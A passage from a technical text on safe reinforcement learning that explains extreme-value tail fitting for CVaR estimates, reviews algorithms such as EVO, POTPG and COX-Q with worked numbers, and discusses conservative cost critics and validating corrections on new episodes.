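Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, describe two ways to estimate the shape and scale. Maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed excesses most probable. The method of moments matches their mean m and variance V:

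ξ = (V − m²)/(2V), σ = m(V + m²)/(2V)

In the worked case, m is 9. If the standard deviation of the 74 excesses is 14.2, V is about 202, so the shape is 0.3 and the scale is 6.3. The threshold is 24. For the worst 5%, s is 0.074/0.05 = 1.48, so the 95% quantile is 26.6 and the CVaR is 36.7. For the 99% quantile, s is 7.4 and the estimate is 41.3, compared with the critic's 33.7.

The shape estimate is uncertain because it rests on only 74 points. The usual large-sample standard error for maximum likelihood is (1 + ξ)/√74, or about 0.15, so shapes from 0 to 0.6 are plausible. In the next table, the mean excess stays at 9 and only the shape changes.

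| Shape | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile | CVaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 62.7 | 36.5 | 72 |
| 0.3 | 41.3 | 79.4 | 36.7 | 112 |
| 0.6 | 37.9 | 97.4 | 37.0 | 216 |

For the worst 5%, the shape hardly affects the estimate, and the fit adds little to a plain average of the worst 50 costs. The fit becomes useful for much rarer outcomes, where a plain average would use only one or two episodes, but the estimate then depends heavily on the shape, which the data barely determine.

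The method of moments also cannot give a shape parameter above 0.5, however heavy the tail is, so it will understate the heaviest tails. Davar and colleagues nevertheless found it more stable than maximum likelihood in their main application.

If the threshold is too low, the excesses include ordinary costs that don't follow the curve, and if it is too high, few excesses remain. Davar and colleagues choose the threshold automatically. They fit the curve at 20 thresholds between the 79th and 98th percentiles, test each fit, and look for the lowest threshold above which no fit is clearly bad. If they find no usable threshold, they use the plain average instead.

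When start states differ, the engineer can divide each excess by the mean excess predicted for that start and fit one curve to all the ratios. This assumes that the tails differ between starts only in scale, which the engineer can check with the group tests described earlier.

### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use such a fit inside training. Their algorithm, EVO, presented at ICML 2025, calculates the mean episode cost and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the costs above it. It then requires

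mean cost + quantile of the fitted excess ≤ limit

This is equivalent to limiting the mean cost, with a safety margin that grows with the fitted tail. If costs are exponentially distributed and the limit of 25 is meant to hold in 90% of episodes, the mean has to stay below 10.9.

The mean is a low threshold for this purpose. The theory concerns the limit as the threshold rises, but 37% of exponential costs lie above their mean. Exponential costs happen to fit at any threshold, while many safety costs don't. In the maze with costs of 10 and 110, the mean is 20 and every excess is 90. For any shape above −1, the fitted density falls as the excess grows, so much of the probability would lie between 20 and 110, where no costs occur. Gao, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the fit may be poor when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones, because the threshold has to be high enough.

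EVO also reuses old episodes and multiplies each old cost by its importance weight. This gives the wrong quantiles, as the earlier example of a safe and a risky action showed. If the new policy is half as likely to take an action that led to a cost of 110, EVO records a cost of 55. The weight should instead multiply that episode's term in the likelihood. The published formula also computes the weight from a single action, although the total cost depends on every action in the episode.

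In eight simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, EVO's average cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. Gao, Zhou and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violation, but single episodes can exceed the limit even when the average is below it. In their SteinGate study, Chemingui and colleagues found that about 99% of EVO's episodes were within the limit on four navigation tasks, though EVO lost a lot of reward on two of them. The method is therefore fairly safe in practice, perhaps because any positive margin tightens the limit, even if the fitted tail is inaccurate.

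There is little evidence on accuracy. Gao, Zhou and colleagues found that the fitted generalized Pareto distribution matched the training data more closely than a Gaussian did, but they didn't check predicted exceedance rates on new episodes. Most of their experiments used only 20 samples per fit, which implies a standard error of at least 0.29 for a shape parameter of 0.3. They prove that EVO's quantile estimate varies less than one from quantile regression, but the proof treats the threshold as known exactly and so leaves out the error in the estimated mean.

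### Training against catastrophic risk

POTPG, an algorithm by Davar and colleagues, deals with much rarer outcomes than EVO does. It minimises CVaR directly, with no reward to maximise and no limit to meet. At each iteration it runs a batch of episodes, fits the tail, and calculates CVaR from the fit. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, repeats the calculation, and uses the change in CVaR to decide how to update that parameter.

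The first test of POTPG used invented costs that followed a generalized Pareto distribution, with shape parameters of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At a CVaR level of 0.998, a batch of 2,000 episodes leaves only four costs in the tail. POTPG approached the best policy faster than an algorithm that averaged those four costs, and its advantage grew with the shape parameter. But its CVaR estimate was much more accurate than the average only when the shape parameter was 0.8. The conditions were also ideal for POTPG, because the costs followed exactly the type of distribution it fits.

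In the second test, the algorithms had to minimise CVaR at level 0.999 by choosing how much of an option's risk to hedge. With 1,000 episodes per batch, the plain average uses a single cost, because only one episode falls in the worst 0.1%. POTPG had clearly lower errors than the plain average in both the policy and the CVaR, especially with these small batches. Neither algorithm converged to the best policy, which Davar and colleagues had found by simulating a million outcomes for each of several policies. They attribute the remaining error to bias in both estimates.

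POTPG needs an extra batch for every policy parameter, so it can't train a neural network with thousands of them. In the October 2026 preprint *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin remove this obstacle with the method of moments, whose formulas let software calculate the effect of every parameter at once. The threshold stays fixed during that calculation. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm uses the ordinary CVaR estimate. They warn that an acceptable fit doesn't prove that the tail follows the curve.

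In their main experiment, they hedged an option on an asset with rare upward jumps. They trained one network with the fitted CVaR and one with the ordinary estimate, both at level 0.999. The table shows the hedging losses on new price paths. The extreme paths are those where the option's payoff is in its top 0.1%.

| Paths | Measure | Ordinary CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
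| | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| | Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme paths | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| | Maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The improvement on extreme paths is large, but Pérez Mendoza and Godin caution that it doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison of four training runs per method, the fitted tail lowered CVaR faster at first, but the two methods reached similar values after about 20 of the 50 passes through the data. The fitted tail made training steadier and changed how the network handled the largest payoffs, but there was little evidence that it lowered the final CVaR.

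Neither study included a cost limit or a cost critic. Their results support fitting the tail when only a handful of costs lie beyond the level of interest, which is not the case at level 0.95 with 1,000 episodes.

### Conservative critics, lower limits and observed costs

An engineer can also leave the estimate uncorrected and make the algorithm more cautious. The table compares three ways to do this.

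| Approach | Cost in reward | Evidence on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Critic that overestimates cost on purpose, as in COX-Q | The policy leaves part of the cost limit unused | Bias of the predicted cost, but no exceedance rates |
| Lower cost limit | About the multiplier times the reduction, if the original estimate was right | None needed to apply it, but the right reduction depends on the critic's error |
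| Multiplier driven by observed costs, as in SL-SAC | Little after training settles, but cost and reward can swing before then | None, because the multiplier doesn't use the critic |

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) is an early example of the first approach. Its critic predicts the probability of failure, and an extra training term raises the predictions for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data. The critic therefore overestimates the risk of unfamiliar actions by design and would fail a two-sided calibration test, but it can still keep the policy safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues more generally that a badly calibrated model is enough for safety if its errors are always pessimistic.

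COX-Q's critic discards the lowest of its pooled quantiles, which raises the mean more directly than the upper tail. Suppose the critic in the worked case discards the lowest 8% of its quantiles. The worst 5% of what remains is the worst 4.6% of the original distribution, so CVaR rises only from 30 to 30.5. The shift can build up over many updates because the critic learns from its own truncated predictions, but the method does not adjust the total shift to match the size of the error.

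In tasks with a speed limit, COX-Q's final policies incurred almost no cost, although the cost limit was 5 per episode. Their rewards were still high, so pessimism doesn't always lower rewards much. In navigation tasks, where costs and large rewards are both rare, Li and colleagues stopped discarding quantiles because discarding them could slow learning.

They also tested COX-Q in a driving simulator, with a cost of 10 for a collision, leaving the road or a serious rule violation, and a limit of 0.01. In 2,000 test episodes at an intersection, COX-Q had 12 collisions, compared with 18 to 183 for the other four methods. But those collisions and two episodes in which the car left the road gave an average cost of 0.07 before discounting, seven times the limit. In an overtaking task, a version of ORAC, the algorithm of McCarthy and colleagues, used the same kind of critic with a different exploration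 rule. It had 97 collisions and ran out of time in 887 episodes, while COX-Q had 99 collisions and never ran out of time. How much a cautious critic hurts task performance thus depends on the rest of the algorithm. Each method had only one training run here, so small differences mean little.

Pessimistic estimates can also cause unnecessary caution in situations that aren't dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that wrongly raised its risk estimate when conditions changed, which led a safety layer to correct actions unnecessarily. *BCPPO* (2026) applies caution more narrowly by penalising actions on which several cost critics disagree. Disagreement can reveal a lack of data, but, as the paper notes, it doesn't prove that an action is unsafe or measure the randomness of outcomes. If a rare collision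 is missing from all the critics' training data, they will agree on a cost estimate that is too low.

Lowering the limit is simpler, but the engineer has to know how the error varies with the true CVaR. If the critic in the worked case always underestimates the CVaR by 6.7, a limit of 23.3 keeps the true CVaR at 30. If it always predicts 30/36.7 of the true value, the right limit is 24.5. If the critic was accurate, a limit of 23.3 reduces reward by about 3.4 units per episode at a multiplier of 0.50.

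Results in *SB-TRPO* (2025) suggest that lowering the cost limit would often reduce reward only slightly. The paper raised the limit from 0 to 15 for several existing algorithms. On easier tasks, their costs rose in line with the new limit, but their rewards hardly improved. On harder tasks, their rewards improved modestly. The paper compared only these two limits.

A multiplier updated from observed costs finds the right overall level without an estimate of the critic's error, but it can't correct a wrong ranking of actions, as the maze example showed. It can also be slow or unstable. *CSPO* (2026) attributes this to using the same size of correction everywhere, which overshoots where cost responds strongly to a change in the policy and recovers slowly where it responds weakly. CSPO adjusts the size of each correction according to how strongly cost responds. It still needs accurate estimates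 of how the policy's parameters affect cost, and these can be noisy when costs are rare.

### Why each correction needs new episodes

The engineer can't test a correction on the episodes used to fit it. In the worked case, the adjusted quantile is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 costs. Exactly 49 costs lie above it (assuming no ties), so it would pass the binomial test on those episodes however badly it performed on others. If the policy stays frozen, the engineer can fit the correction on the 1,000 episodes that revealed the error and test it on 1,000 new ones.

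That second test has to allow for chance in both batches. Because the adjusted quantile has its own sampling error, a one-sided test against an exceedance rate of exactly 5% would reject a correctly adjusted quantile about 10% of the time. Testing against a tolerance, such as a true rate of 7.5%, avoids treating a small error in the adjustment as a failure. If the correction fails, the engineer needs another batch for the next one.

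When training resumes, the correction changes the policy. Raising the predicted CVaR from 30 to 36.7 makes the multiplier rise, and the policy then avoids some of the situations in which the critic was wrong. Suppose the new policy has a true CVaR of 28 and the unadjusted critic predicts 26. The critic is only 2 too low, but the old adjustment still adds 6.7. The adjusted estimate is therefore 32.7, and the multiplier keeps rising even though the policy already meets the limit.

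The error can also grow when the penalty increases, because training then pushes the policy harder toward actions with a low predicted cost, including those whose cost the critic underestimates most. An adjustment fitted to the old actions doesn't account for the new ones. The engineer can use adaptive updates and betting tests to track these changes during training, then freeze the policy and the corrected critic and run one full test on both.

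That test should include the differences between actions, because a correction can otherwise pass by removing almost all of them, as Prasad's rescaling did in the Atari games.
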